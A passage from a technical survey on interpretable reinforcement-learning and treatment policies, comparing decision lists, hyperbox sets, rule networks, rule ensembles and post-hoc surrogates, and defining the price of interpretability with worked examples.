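| Zhang and colleagues' lists | 77.6 | 14.5 | 71.9 | 18.6 |
| Outcome weighted learning (flexible) | 72.9 | 28.0 | 71.0 | 25.0 |
| Judges and doctors | 69.4 | – | 68.3 | – |

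Including costs in the goal lowers the average outcome by 2.5 points for bail and 5 points for asthma. These losses come from the choice of goal, since the method produces readable lists with or without costs.

The comparison with outcome weighted learning shows no loss from using rules, but it doesn't show that the lists are close to optimal. Outcome weighted learning can draw much more complicated boundaries than a list, so its lower score probably reflects how it learns. The lists' lead over judges and doctors is also uncertain, because Lakkaraju and Rudin rely on a model's prediction of the outcome wherever a list recommends something other than what happened. If a judge noticed something in court that isn't in the records, the prediction may be wrong, and there is no way to detect the mistake from the data.

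### Treating anyone who falls in a box

Decision sets can avoid conflicts if all their rules recommend the same action. Tschernutter, Hatt and Feuerriegel (2022), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Learning via Hyperbox Search*, use this form to choose between two treatments, again with a single decision per patient. They illustrate it with a made-up example:

- Treat if age is at most 60, weight is at most 80 kg and symptoms are mild.
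- Treat if age is at most 40, weight is at most 80 kg and symptoms are severe.
- Treat if age is at most 30, weight is at most 100 kg and symptoms are severe.
- Otherwise, do not treat.

Each rule gives a range for one or more variables. With two variables the ranges form a rectangle, and with more they form a "hyperbox". A 25-year-old who weighs 75 kg and has severe symptoms falls in two boxes, but both rules recommend treatment, so either one alone fully explains the recommendation. Explaining why a patient goes untreated by default still requires all the rules.

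The method looks for the best policy with at most M boxes, using estimates of outcomes like those for the decision lists. It only needs to consider boxes that fit tightly around some group of patients, but n patients can form up to 2ⁿ groups. Tschernutter and colleagues therefore start with a few boxes and solve an easier version of the problem, in which a policy may use a fraction of a box. They then search for a missing box that would improve the solution, add it, and repeat until no such box remains. If the solution still uses a fraction of any box, they pick one of those boxes and solve the problem twice, once with the box and once without it. This procedure can in principle find the best policy, but in their experiments they stopped it after 50 rounds of such choices.

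They also prove that, with enough boxes and patients, this form can approximate practically any two-treatment policy as closely as desired. The theorem does not specify how many boxes this takes, so we can infer little from it about policies short enough to read. They present the result as an advantage over earlier methods for lists and trees, but a list or tree of unlimited length can also express any collection of boxes.

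The number of boxes matters in their main simulation, where the best treatment depends on whether the product of four patient characteristics, each between −1 and 1, is positive or negative. Patients need treatment in eight of the 16 combinations of signs. Changing any one sign reverses the best treatment, so no box can cover two of the eight without including patients who should not be treated, and an exact policy needs eight boxes. Tschernutter and colleagues tested limits of one, three, five and ten boxes and measured regret, the difference in outcome between a learned policy and the best possible one. At the higher limits, regret was about the same as for a neural network, although some regret is unavoidable with five boxes.

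Lists and trees did only slightly better than a simple linear rule in that simulation. Tschernutter and colleagues attribute this to the lack of an approximation guarantee. Another likely reason is that many such methods add one test or line at a time. Here, knowing even three of the four signs doesn't help identify the best treatment, so early steps seem useless. Every method also had the true average outcomes and treatment probabilities, which are never known with real data.

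For a test with clinicians, the researchers used data from 1,056 patients in an HIV trial to learn a five-box policy that chooses between one drug and a combination of two. Nine of ten practitioners rated the policies above the midpoint on a scale from "black box" to "fully transparent", and nine said they would consider using them. These opinions do not show whether the practitioners could apply the rules correctly.

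### A neural network made of rules

Baugh and colleagues apply rules to problems in which actions affect later states. They train a neural network whose units behave like "and" and "or", then turn it into written rules. An input $x_i$ is 1 if a statement is true and −1 if it is false. Each unit computes

$$\hat y=\tanh\Big(\sum_i w_i x_i+\beta\Big),\qquad \beta=\delta\Big(\max_i|w_i|-\sum_i|w_i|\Big)$$

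where the $w_i$ are learned weights and a positive output means "true". With δ = 1, the unit acts as "and". For example, two inputs with weights of 6 give β = −6. If both inputs are true, the sum is 12 − 6 = 6, which is positive. If only one is true, it is 0 − 6 = −6. With δ = −1, β becomes +6, and one true input is enough, so the unit acts as "or". The first layer of the network forms combinations of conditions, and the second has one "or" unit for each action.

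The network learns by PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. During training, its outputs also give each action a probability. Two "or" units could still be positive at once and recommend different actions, so an extra training term pushes each unit towards the probability of its action. If the policy almost always picks one action, only that action's unit should end up positive.

Extraction then takes four steps:

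1. Remove every connection that the policy can do without.
2. Replace each remaining weight with 6, 0 or −6.
3. Remove unnecessary connections again.
4. Write each unit as a rule.

For policies that choose at random, step 2 changes only the first layer, and each written rule gives a probability for every action. The corridor provides an example. If the agent sees only the walls beside it, cells 1 and 2 look the same but require different actions. Any fixed choice for both leaves the agent stuck, so the best policy picks at random between them and needs nine steps on average. The learned rules were close to this:

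- If there is a wall on the left only, go right with probability 0.959.
- If there is no wall on either side, go left with probability 0.581.

The table compares average returns. In Blackjack, a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1. In Taxi, the agent collects and delivers a passenger, and in Door Corridor it opens three doors on the way to a goal. In Blackjack, Taxi and the corridor with walls only, the agent chooses actions at random according to the learned probabilities.

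| Problem | Ordinary network | Rule network before extraction | After extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, cell number visible | −3.00 | −3.00 | −3.00 |
| Corridor, only walls visible | −9.34 | −9.34 | −9.61 |
| Blackjack | −0.057 | −0.068 | −0.099 |
| Taxi | 7.55 | 7.42 | 7.60 |
| Door Corridor | −8.00 | −8.00 | −8.00 |

In Blackjack, extraction reduced the return per hand by 0.031, about three times the 0.011 reduction from training the rule network in place of an ordinary one. The extracted rules were also hard to read. One program had 37 ordinary rules and 201 rules with probabilities, and the probabilistic rules shown in the paper each listed dozens of conditions.

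Baugh and colleagues could not train the rule network directly on Taxi, so they trained it to copy an ordinary network. When the extracted policies always took their most likely action, they failed to finish from an average of 3.3 of the 300 possible starting states. The average result for Taxi does not show these failures.

Most of the damage comes from step 2. In one Door Corridor run, three combinations of conditions supported the same action with weights of 1.29, 0.76 and 4.33. The combination with weight 0.76 was too weak to trigger the action alone. Extraction changed all three weights to 6, so that combination could now trigger the action alone, and the rules recommended two actions at once. This happened in only one of 32 training runs. Six others never learned to finish the corridor, and the remaining 25 produced rules that reached the goal in the fewest possible steps.

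### Adding up many rules

The weights lost in extraction suggest another approach, which is to keep them in the final policy. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Rule Ensembles*, give each action a its own collection of weighted rules and add up the weights of those that apply:

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{i}\beta_{a,i}\,\phi_{a,i}(s)$$

Here $\phi_{a,i}(s)$ is 1 if rule i for action a applies in state s and 0 otherwise, and $\beta_{a,i}$ is the rule's weight. The total Q estimates the return from taking action a and acting well afterwards. The policy takes the action with the highest Q. As new experience arrives, the method repeatedly removes the rule with the smallest weight, looks for a better one and recalculates all the weights.

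With ten rules per action, the method matched standard algorithms on most of seven problems. In Mountain Car, where a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, it scored −147.7, and DQN, a standard neural network method, scored −147.5. In Taxi it scored −21.5, far below DQN (3.3) and a method that stores a separate value for every state and action (10.6). It did beat a PPO network (−64.1) in Taxi, but that is a weak baseline, because Baugh and colleagues trained a PPO network to about 7.6 on the same problem.

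More rules did not always help. When Yang and colleagues tried up to 50 rules per action in Mountain Car, the policy earned its highest return with 10 but reached the goal most often with 50.

Adding up rules removes much of the independence that makes decision sets readable. Three of the Mountain Car rules show why:

| Action | Condition on velocity | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Push left | between −0.006 and 0.009 | −8.3 |
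| Do nothing | between −0.007 and 0.007 | −5.8 |
| Push right | at most 0 | −28.2 |

A car rolling slowly backwards at −0.003 meets all three conditions. Each rule counts against its action, but the car has to take one of the three actions. To find out which, a reader has to add up all the rules that apply to each action and compare the totals. In a decision set without conflicts, one matching rule determines the action.

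The weight of a single rule cannot show which action is better, and this is a problem even for the paper's own explanations. One Blackjack rule subtracts 0.538 from the value of stopping when the player has at most 20 and the dealer shows 9 or higher. Yang and colleagues interpret it as suggesting that a player with 20 might do better to take another card. But another rule adds 0.349 to the value of stopping at 20 or more, and the decision also depends on the total for taking a card.

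Plotting a policy can help explain it when there are only two inputs. Yang and colleagues plot Mountain Car's values by position and velocity, so a reader can see where each action has the highest total without interpreting each rule separately. Such a plot is much harder to draw for ten inputs.

### Checking and changing individual rules

The clearest practical benefit of rule policies is that people can question individual rules. Zhang and colleagues offer a medical reason for each rule in the depression list. For example, patients with severe physical anxiety and slowed thinking may gain little from psychotherapy, which would explain why the first rule assigns them only the drug. A psychiatrist can dispute that reason without knowing how the algorithm works. The researchers could also compare their breast cancer list directly with a rule doctors proposed in 1985, and the two agreed for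 92% of patients.

A reader can also check a decision list for unfair treatment, but this requires following the later lines. The first line of the bail list releases women without conditions if they have a minor charge and no previous offence. In most cases, a man with the same charge and no previous offence reaches a later line that also releases him without conditions. The exception is a man with at least five recent addresses who is under 50 or has a prior arrest. No other line mentions sex, so deleting "female" from the first line would remove this difference, but the effect on outcomes would still need testing.

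Baugh and colleagues tested edits of this kind in Door Corridor. In one new version, the agent had to operate the goal from the cell in front of it instead of walking onto it. In another, it had to walk onto the goal and then operate it. An ordinary network trained on the original task failed at both. The researchers rewrote the extracted rules by hand, and the new policies finished both tasks in the fewest possible steps without further training. These are the rules for the first version, where a₁ to a₁₂ are features that the network learned from the agent's view:

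- If a₅ and a₈, turn right.
- If a₂ and not a₁, go forward.
- If a₃, operate the object in front.
- If a₁ and a₁₂ and not a₃, operate the object in front.

The last rule requires a₁ and the forward rule requires its absence, so the two can never conflict. Anyone who adds a rule for a new action has to check it against the other rules for conflicts. They also need to know what each feature means. Baugh and colleagues worked this out by describing the features in terms of the cells the agent sees.

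These edits were easy because both new tasks differ from the original only at the goal. Changing an earlier action could take the agent to states it never reached during training, where nobody has checked the remaining rules. An expert can judge a single rule by reading it, but has to run the edited policy to measure its return.

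## Policies readable by design and explanations added afterwards

Baugh and colleagues' corridor rules, "if in cell 1, go left" and "if not in cell 1, go right", are a readable policy if they determine the agent's steps. If a neural network determines the steps and the rules describe what it does, they are a post-hoc explanation, an account of an opaque model's behaviour that researchers produce after training.

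The difference matters most when the rules contain a mistake. If the rules are the policy, a mistake can lower the return, but a reader still knows what the agent will do. A mistake in rules that only explain a network misleads the reader, though it does not affect the return because the network acts as before.

How rules were learned does not determine whether they are a policy or an explanation added afterwards. Of the 14 rule-based works that Saulières lists, 12 learn the rules directly and two train an opaque policy first, then fit rules to imitate it. Among the decision-tree works, 10 learn the tree directly and 17 fit it to an opaque policy. A simpler model trained to imitate an opaque policy is called a surrogate. It serves as an explanation while the opaque policy chooses the actions, and becomes the policy if it takes over that role.

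### Tools for explaining an opaque policy

A saliency map colours the parts of an image according to how strongly they affect a network's output. One method blurs a small region, measures how much the output changes, and repeats this across the image. Others mask whole objects or calculate how sensitive the output is to each pixel.

Feature attribution explains a single decision by giving each input a weight, and it works for inputs of any kind. LIME, a widely used tool, creates many variations of the state in which the decision was made and records the network's action in each. It then fits a simple model to these records, and the model's weights show which inputs mattered near that state.

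A surrogate can cover the whole policy instead of one decision. Researchers record the states a network visits and the actions it takes, then train rules or a tree to predict the action from the state. The usual measure of success is fidelity, the share of cases in which the surrogate agrees with the network:

$$\text{fidelity}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}\{\hat\pi(s_i)=\pi(s_i)\}$$

Here π is the network's policy, π̂ is the surrogate, and $s_1$ to $s_n$ are the states tested. For continuous actions, such as how hard to accelerate, exact agreement is too strict a test, so researchers instead measure the average squared difference between the two policies' actions.

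### What 95% agreement allows

A surrogate with 95% fidelity disagrees with the network five times on average over a task of 100 steps. If disagreements are independent and equally likely at every step, only 0.6% of runs have no disagreements. That share rises to 37% at 99% fidelity and 90% at 99.9%.

As on the four-cell grid, the number of disagreements matters less than where they fall. Suppose we lengthen the corridor to 101 cells and reverse the controls in five of them. A network that has learned which cells are reversed reaches the end in 100 steps. The surrogate "always go right" agrees with the network on 95 of those steps, but when used in its place, it gets no further than the first reversed cell and earns the lowest possible return. It is also a poor explanation of the network, because it leaves out the five steps that make the task difficult.

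Fidelity also depends on which states the researchers test. They usually test states that the network visits, but a surrogate acting alone may make one mistake and end up in states where nobody has compared it with the network.

### Testing saliency maps by experiment

A saliency map doesn't come with a fidelity score, so people have to interpret it, and they seldom check their interpretations. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) surveyed 90 papers and found 46 claims about game-playing agents that relied on saliency maps. Forty of them proposed explanations of the agent's behaviour, but only three of the 46 came with further experimental evidence. Some were impossible to test, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy.

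Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations of their own by changing the state of the game, whereas saliency methods change only the picture. In Breakout, the saliency map highlighted a gap in the wall of bricks, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim the ball through such gaps. If so, the gap should have stayed highlighted when they shifted the whole pattern of bricks sideways, but the highlighting grew weaker or stronger depending on where the gap was on the screen.

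The other two tests used Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The map often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's figure. The researchers altered the score display in four ways, for example by freezing it or resetting it to zero every few steps. Each change affected the agent's reward, often because the agent died early, but the score's highlighting changed over time almost as it did in a normal game. The map therefore did not show which changes would hurt the agent's performance most.

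Enemies also seemed to be highlighted more as they approached the player, as if the agent were responding to danger. Measurements over 1,000 frames showed no consistent relationship between distance and highlighting. When the researchers changed the enemies' positions, the correlation between the two was within 0.07 of zero for all five enemies.

These experiments cover two games and one kind of network, so they don't show how often such interpretations fail elsewhere. Atrey and colleagues still consider saliency maps useful for generating hypotheses, which experiments then have to test.

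### Rudin's argument for readable models

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that when lives or liberty are at stake, people should use readable models instead of relying on explanations of opaque ones. The argument is about predictions, such as whether a released prisoner will be arrested again, and has three premises.

Rudin argues that every explanation of an opaque model is wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model completely would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the reader can't tell when.

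Even a surrogate that always agrees with the original model may rely on different inputs. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores of COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. Their model used race, and they concluded that COMPAS did too. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in such data, so a surrogate can use race to reproduce scores that don't depend on it directly. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) adds that many different explanations can fit the same decision, so a company can choose the one that suits it without anyone noticing. Explanations can also reassure people for no good reason. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) cites an experiment in which explanation tools produced plausible results for untrained models.

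The premise is strongest for explanations that claim to cover the whole model. A narrower statement, such as "this agent never walks into a wall to its north", can be entirely true even though it leaves out most of what the network does. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues that explanations of single decisions can add to an overall understanding if researchers set careful limits on them and test them. In rare cases, a network can also be translated completely and faithfully, like the Breakout network that two AI models turned into program code. But Rudin's reasoning then applies directly, because the program could play the game itself.

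Rudin concedes that readable models take more computation and expert time, but argues that high stakes justify the extra work because a flawed decision about someone's health or freedom does more harm. Complicated models also make clerical mistakes more likely. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information, so if 1% of entries contain a typing error, more than half of all questionnaires contain at least one.

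However, high stakes also make any loss of performance more harmful. For this reason, McCarthy, Nair and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Boolean Decision Rules for Reinforcement Learning Policy Summarisation* that performance should perhaps come first when safety is a concern. High stakes are therefore a reason to choose a readable model only if it performs about as well as the opaque one.

Rudin also argues that a model that is both accurate and interpretable often exists. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Rudin's general explanation is that when data are limited, many different models often have nearly the same accuracy. The larger and more varied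 this group of models, which Rudin calls the Rashomon set, the more likely it is to include a simple one.

Rudin presents this as a theory, and the evidence for it comes mainly from tables of meaningful features such as age. Even with such tables, there are exceptions. On Lakkaraju and colleagues' medical data, keeping the rules short lowered the AUC.

The reasoning also needs changes before it applies to policies. Policies can tie, as they did on the four-cell grid, because several actions are equally good in a state or because a good policy never reaches that state. A shortage of data doesn't explain the ties when an agent learns in a simulator, since it can collect as much data as it needs. A larger task may have many optimal policies but no short one.

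Rudin suggests banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how accurate readable alternatives are. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes the ban as requiring the organisation to prove that no comparable readable model exists, and predicts that few opaque models, if any, would qualify. This is hard to prove because failing to find such a model doesn't show that none exists. The exact methods for decision sets can prove it, but only for small problems.

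### Rules that describe a network

McCarthy and colleagues used rules only as an explanation. They trained networks to cross a 5 × 5 grid and reach a goal without stepping in lava, using a picture of the whole board as input. The networks reached the goal in 97% of test runs, and their average reward was 1.83 out of a maximum of 1.9.

The researchers recorded the agents' actions in 1,500 runs and fitted two small decision sets to them. One predicts whether the agent turns or moves forward, and the other predicts whether a turn is to the right or left. The conditions describe only a block of 3 × 2 squares in front of the agent. There are six rules in total:

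| Prediction | Condition | How often the agent did this |
|---|---|---|
| Turn | Lava ahead | 99% |
| Turn | Wall ahead | 58% |
| Turn right, not left | Wall on the left | 88% |
| Turn right, not left | Goal on the right | 100% |
| Turn right, not left | Lava ahead and diagonally ahead to the right | 85% |
| Turn right, not left | Lava ahead, other two squares (left and diagonally right) empty | 69% |

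The first decision set has a fidelity of 80% and the second 84%. The 80% overstates how well the first set predicts turns, for which its F1 score is only 62%. Together, these two figures imply that the set correctly predicted a turn on about 16% of steps and "forward", the default, on about 64%.

The second rule in the table, to turn at a wall, is common sense, and McCarthy and colleagues describe it as something the agent should always do. But the agents turned only 58% of the time and otherwise pushed forward into the wall. Some of these forward moves may come from the few failed runs in which an agent got stuck. Even so, a reader who saw the rule without its score would think the agents behaved more sensibly than they did.

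McCarthy and colleagues preferred explanations added afterwards because some earlier readable policies had performed worse than the networks they replaced. They did not make that comparison on the lava grid or test the rules as a policy. The rules would probably do poorly, because they do not direct the agent towards a distant goal when it is on an open part of the board.

### Rules that take over from a network

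In *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning*, Coppens, Steckelmacher and colleagues (2021) use their learned rules to choose actions. If a network gives two actions nearly the same probability, either will do, so the rule learner can choose whichever makes the rules simpler. The method accepts any action whose probability is at least 90% of the highest.

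To learn from these sets of acceptable actions, they changed the score that CN2 uses to choose rules:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\hat E}{E}\left(\frac{\hat P}{\hat E}-\frac{P}{E}\right)$$

E is the number of recorded states, and P is the number in which the rule's action is acceptable. Ê and P̂ are the same counts for only the states that the rule covers. The first factor is higher for rules that cover more states, and the second is higher for rules whose accuracy is further above the overall average.

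Their test grid shows why this helps. An agent has to reach the top-right corner of a 20 × 20 grid with a few muddy cells near the middle. Ignoring the mud, both up and right are optimal in most cells, and the rule "if x is at most 18, go right" covers 380 of the 399 cells outside the goal and is correct in all of them. If the researchers had recorded only one optimal action per cell, chosen at random, the rule would appear correct in only about 53% of those 380 cells.

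Ordinary CN2 divided the grid into several regions. The new version needed two rules, which send the agent to the right-hand edge and then up. From some starting cells, these rules lead through the mud, where the penalty is 10 points per cell instead of the 1 point for a normal step. Refining them produced a list of seven rules that avoids the mud and is optimal again.

The main experiment used a level of a Mario game in which the agent collects red coins and avoids green and blue ones. From 50 recorded games, the method learned an ordered list of ten rules, including the default. Seven lead to "jump" and three to "move right". The ninth rule has no effect because the default after it also leads to "jump". When these rules controlled Mario, he jumped too often to finish the level and earned a low return. Coppens and colleagues point out that requiring higher fidelity would not fix this, because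 some mistakes do much more harm than others.

They refined the list in four steps:

1. Let the network play, and note each state in which the rules would have chosen a different action.
2. Add these states to the training data of the rule responsible.
3. Balance them with states that the rule already handled correctly.
4. Run the rule learner again, starting from the existing rule.

Coppens and colleagues describe this as correcting mistakes that affect performance, but these steps collect every disagreement, harmful or not. The refined rules achieved about the same return as the network over 50 games, but they are harder to read. One has seven conditions, three of which only exclude different objects from the same square. It falls under a general rule for jumping, but its action is to move right, which Mario must do to finish the level. They suggest showing readers the general rules first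 and the refinements as details. A reader who stopped at the general rules would miss some of the actions that make the policy work.

Continuous actions need a different kind of rule. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) divides the states into regions and gives each region a formula for the action. In Mountain Car, two rules matched the network's performance. One sets the acceleration to 0.8x + 0.4 and the other to 0.6x − 0.5v − 0.9, where x is position and v is velocity. Three conditions determine which formula applies, and some compare a weighted sum of position and velocity with a threshold. A person could work out the action by hand but might struggle to put the conditions into words.

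The researchers tested the method on nine tasks against other surrogates, including ordinary decision trees and Cubist, an older method whose rules have simpler conditions and also end in formulas. They improved each surrogate by repeatedly retraining it on states where it disagreed with the network. The table gives return as a percentage of the network's return. Size counts the conditions and numbers a reader has to take in.

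| Task | ORCAID: return | Size | Tree: return | Size | Cubist: return | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 98% | 24 | 99% | 185 | 97% | 49 |
| Lunar Lander | 90% | 316 | 39% | 4,099 | 88% | 1,161 |
| Double pendulum on a cart | 103% | 146 | 5% | 4,147 | 69% | 1,595 |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 89% | 720 | 17% | 4,238 | 86% | 850 |
| Half Cheetah (running robot) | 78% | 3,215 | 47% | 6,032 | 85% | 7,500 |

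ORCAID's models are much smaller than the trees and usually perform better, but a policy with few rules can still be hard to read. The Hopper model has at most 16 regions and a total size of 720, so each region averages at least 45 items. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues used six language models to judge readability, and these rated ORCAID above the trees on most tasks. The researchers left testing with people for later work.

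The Hopper results also show that fidelity may be a poor predictor of return. The tree's average squared error was 0.056, almost as low as ORCAID's 0.051, but the tree earned only 17% of the network's return. RuleFit, another rule-based method, copied the network less closely, with an error of 0.077, and still earned 85%. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues explain that small errors can build up over time and lead the agent along a different path.

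### Finding faults in a network that stays in charge

On Half Cheetah, even the best surrogate loses 15% of the return, and with a size of 7,500 it is hardly readable. Anyone who needs the network's full performance has to keep the network unless someone finds a better readable policy. Rudin's proposed ban would allow this, since no equally good readable model is known. Post-hoc explanations are then one of the few ways to look for faults. In one medical example, a network relied on the word "portable" printed on X-ray images, which describes the equipment and not the patient. Rudin acknowledges that either a readable model or an explanation would have revealed the problem.

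Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025), in *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, use partial rules to search for faults systematically:

1. Learn rules for the actions a network takes or avoids. Keep only those that are at least 90% accurate and apply in at least 1% of cases.
2. Extend each rule by symmetry. In Pac-Man, for example, "don't go north if there is a wall and no food to the north" gives matching rules for the other three directions.
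3. Let the network play while the extended rules override its actions, and compare the rewards.

If the overrides help, the network has learned something useful in one situation but failed to apply it in similar ones. The rule about walls and food revealed this fault in two Pac-Man levels. The networks had learned related rules for other directions, but with unnecessary conditions.

Across six Pac-Man levels, between 8% and 16% of the extended rule sets significantly raised the reward, compared with at most 2% of random changes to the network's actions. The evidence from five driving tasks is weaker. The rate for extended rule sets was 5% to 16%, and in three tasks randomly generated rules exposed more faults than the extended ones. Up to 5% of rule sets that make no difference would also pass the significance test.

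Combining the most useful rule sets led to larger gains. In the largest Pac-Man level without power capsules, the average reward rose from 785 to 1,195, while doubling the network's training raised it only to 796. In one driving task, it rose from 48 to 194, compared with 74 after extra training. At a road junction, it rose only from 11.5 to 12.7. In all these tests, the rules were used alongside the network, which still chose the action whenever no rule determined it.

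Rules can also suggest why a network behaves badly. Some of the Pac-Man agents, trained with PPO, chased ghosts recklessly and often ran into dangerous ones. Ghosts are harmless only for a short time after Pac-Man eats a capsule. In the smallest level, the rules learned from these agents mentioned ghosts about as often as rules from more careful agents trained with DQN (a ratio of 0.78 compared with 0.82), but mentioned whether a ghost was harmless much less often (0.21 compared with 0.60). Tappler and colleagues conclude that the reckless agents rarely consider whether a ghost is harmless. A direct test would be to switch a nearby ghost between harmless and dangerous and see whether the agent changes course, much as Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies in Amidar.

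## How the cost of a readable policy is defined

The decision tree that Lopez-Miguel and colleagues fitted to a network earned only 17% of the network's return on the one-legged Hopper robot. The price of interpretability is only the part of such a loss that would remain with the best possible tree of the same size. Measuring it requires knowing how well that tree would perform, even if no algorithm has found it.

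### The best policy of a readable form

*Interpretable Policies and the Price of Interpretability in Hypertension Treatment Planning*, a study of blood pressure drugs, defines the price as

$$\mathrm{PI}(\Pi_I)=J(\pi^*)-\max_{\pi\in\Pi_I}J(\pi)$$

Here π* is the unrestricted optimal policy, and $\Pi_I$ is the set of policies of the chosen readable form, such as decision sets with at most ten short rules. The paper studies "monotone" policies, which never give a sicker patient less intense treatment, but the definition works for any form.

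The performance loss from requiring a readable policy is never negative, because no readable policy can beat the best policy of any kind. The loss also can't rise when the policy's required form becomes less restrictive. Decision sets with up to eight rules of three conditions can express every tree of depth 3, so their performance loss is at most that of those trees.

*Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the performance lost by using a smaller tree is known exactly. A robot must find its way out of a maze, and each move has a 10% chance of taking it to the wrong neighbouring cell. The only optimal policy takes 12.8 steps on average and needs a tree of depth 4. The best tree of depth 2 takes 13.3 steps on average because it steers the robot around a staircase-shaped corner of the maze and makes poor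 moves if the robot slips into that corner anyway. Limiting the tree to depth 2 therefore adds half a step, while a limit of depth 4 adds none. A limit of depth 3 adds more than zero but no more than half a step.

The performance lost by requiring a readable policy depends on the best policy that the readable form allows, so the size of any one optimal policy is a poor guide to it. In some of Andriushchenko and colleagues' test problems, a tree of depth 2 was optimal, although the optimal policy a standard solver computed did not fit into a tree of depth 5.

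### Two sources of loss

If $\pi_I$ is the best readable policy and $\hat\pi$ is the one an algorithm actually learned, the total loss has two parts:

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)=\underbrace{J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_I)}_{\text{price}}+\underbrace{J(\pi_I)-J(\hat\pi)}_{\text{learning loss}}$$

The learning loss may come from a poor search or too little data. Some researchers measure only this part. For example, *Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization* (2026), which covers single treatment decisions, compares each learned policy with the best policy that uses a weighted sum of a person's characteristics. A policy can have no learning loss and still be useless. Suppose a policy for the four-cell grid must always take the same action. Every such policy earns 0 from the top-left cell, so "always go right" is as good as any other. Its learning loss is 0, but its price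 is the full 98.01.

In *Interpretable Policies for Dynamic Product Recommendations*, Petrik and Luss (2016) report a result that shows both losses. They simulated customers browsing 25 products, with one recommendation on each product's page, using data from a sailing boat rental company. To keep the policy readable, they let the recommendation depend only on the product on the page. On their scale, making no recommendations scores 0%, and a "clairvoyant" policy that also knows what type of customer is browsing scores 100%.

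In one of ten simulated problems, their solver's policy scored 57.3% after 50 minutes of computation, 42.7 points below the clairvoyant policy. A much simpler method, which recommends whatever suits the people who usually view a page, scored 66.7% with a policy of the same form. At least 9.4 points of the solver's gap were therefore learning loss, and at most 33.3 were the price. The solver scored higher than the simpler method in the other nine problems, but we can't tell from the scores alone how much of the remaining gap was price. The price here also mixes the effect of readability with the effect of not knowing the customer's type, which the clairvoyant policy uses but a real website wouldn't have.

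Comparing a learned tree with a neural network also measures the sum of the two losses if the network is optimal. If it isn't, the measured gap is smaller than the sum by the amount the network falls short of the optimum. A readable policy can then even outperform the network, as ORCAID did on the double pendulum, where its return was 103% of the network's.

### Why the starting point matters

An unrestricted MDP has at least one policy that is optimal from every starting state. Solving the Bellman equation gives such a policy by selecting the best action in each state separately. This works because the choice in one state doesn't limit the choices in any other. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage* (Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues, 2021) calls this independence "rectangularity", a term from robust optimisation.

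In a readable policy, all the states that a rule covers must share an action, so a change that helps in one state may hurt in another. The best compromise depends on how often each state occurs.

In a problem with two states, A and B, and a single decision, suppose action 1 gives a reward of 10 in A and 0 in B, while action 2 gives 0 in A and 6 in B. An unrestricted policy can take action 1 in A and action 2 in B, but a policy with one rule for both states must use the same action in both.

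| Chance of starting in A | Unrestricted optimum | Always action 1 | Always action 2 | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.4 | 1.0 | 5.4 | 1.0 |
| 37.5% | 7.5 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 50% | 8.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 90% | 9.6 | 9.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If p is the chance of starting in A, action 1 earns 10p on average and action 2 earns 6(1 − p). The two are equal at p = 37.5%, where the preferred action changes and the reward lost by using a readable policy is highest. If every case starts in the same state, no reward is lost.

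A rule chosen for one population can therefore do badly in another. When the starting states are equally likely, the best shared action is action 1. In a population where only 10% of cases start in A, that rule earns 1.0, while the other action would earn 5.4. Requiring a shared action accounts for only 1.0 point of the loss in the new population, and keeping the old rule accounts for the other 4.4.

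The starting distribution also has a large effect on the price in realistic problems. *Interpretable Policies and the Price of Interpretability in Hypertension Treatment Planning* estimates it at about 18 quality-adjusted life years per 100,000 patients if everyone starts healthy, but 121 to 129 if the starting weight is uniform.

When decisions follow one another, the policy also affects how often each state comes up. Petrik and Luss's simpler method chooses each recommendation to suit a page's usual visitors, but the new recommendations change who visits the page. They tried to correct for this with three rounds of simulating the new visitors and choosing again. The score rose in two of the ten problems, stayed the same in four and fell in four, in one case from 19.8% to 10.0%. Smith (1971), in *Markov Decisions on a Partitioned State Space*, had already warned that repeated improvement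 of this general kind might not reach the best restricted policy.

### When a coin flip helps

In the example with states A and B, choosing at random doesn't help. If the two starting states are equally likely, a policy that mixes the two actions has a return between 3 and 5, depending on the mix. Choosing at random doesn't help in any other problem with a single decision either, because the return of a mixture is an average of the returns of its actions.

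Over several steps, a mixture can beat every fixed choice, as in Baugh and colleagues' corridor when the agent saw only the walls. On the four-cell grid without any tests, an agent that always goes right or always goes down gets stuck halfway. Now let the agent toss a coin at each step and go right on heads and down on tails. Its first move takes it to a cell next to the goal whichever way the coin lands. From there, each toss has a 50% chance of taking it to the goal, and otherwise it bumps into a wall and tries again. The value V of a cell next to the goal satisfies

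$$V=0.99\,(0.5\times 100+0.5\,V)$$

which gives 98.02. The top-left cell is one step further away and is worth 97.04. On average the agent needs three steps instead of two, and its normalised return is 0.83. Allowing random choices reduces the price of a policy without tests from 98.01 to 0.97.

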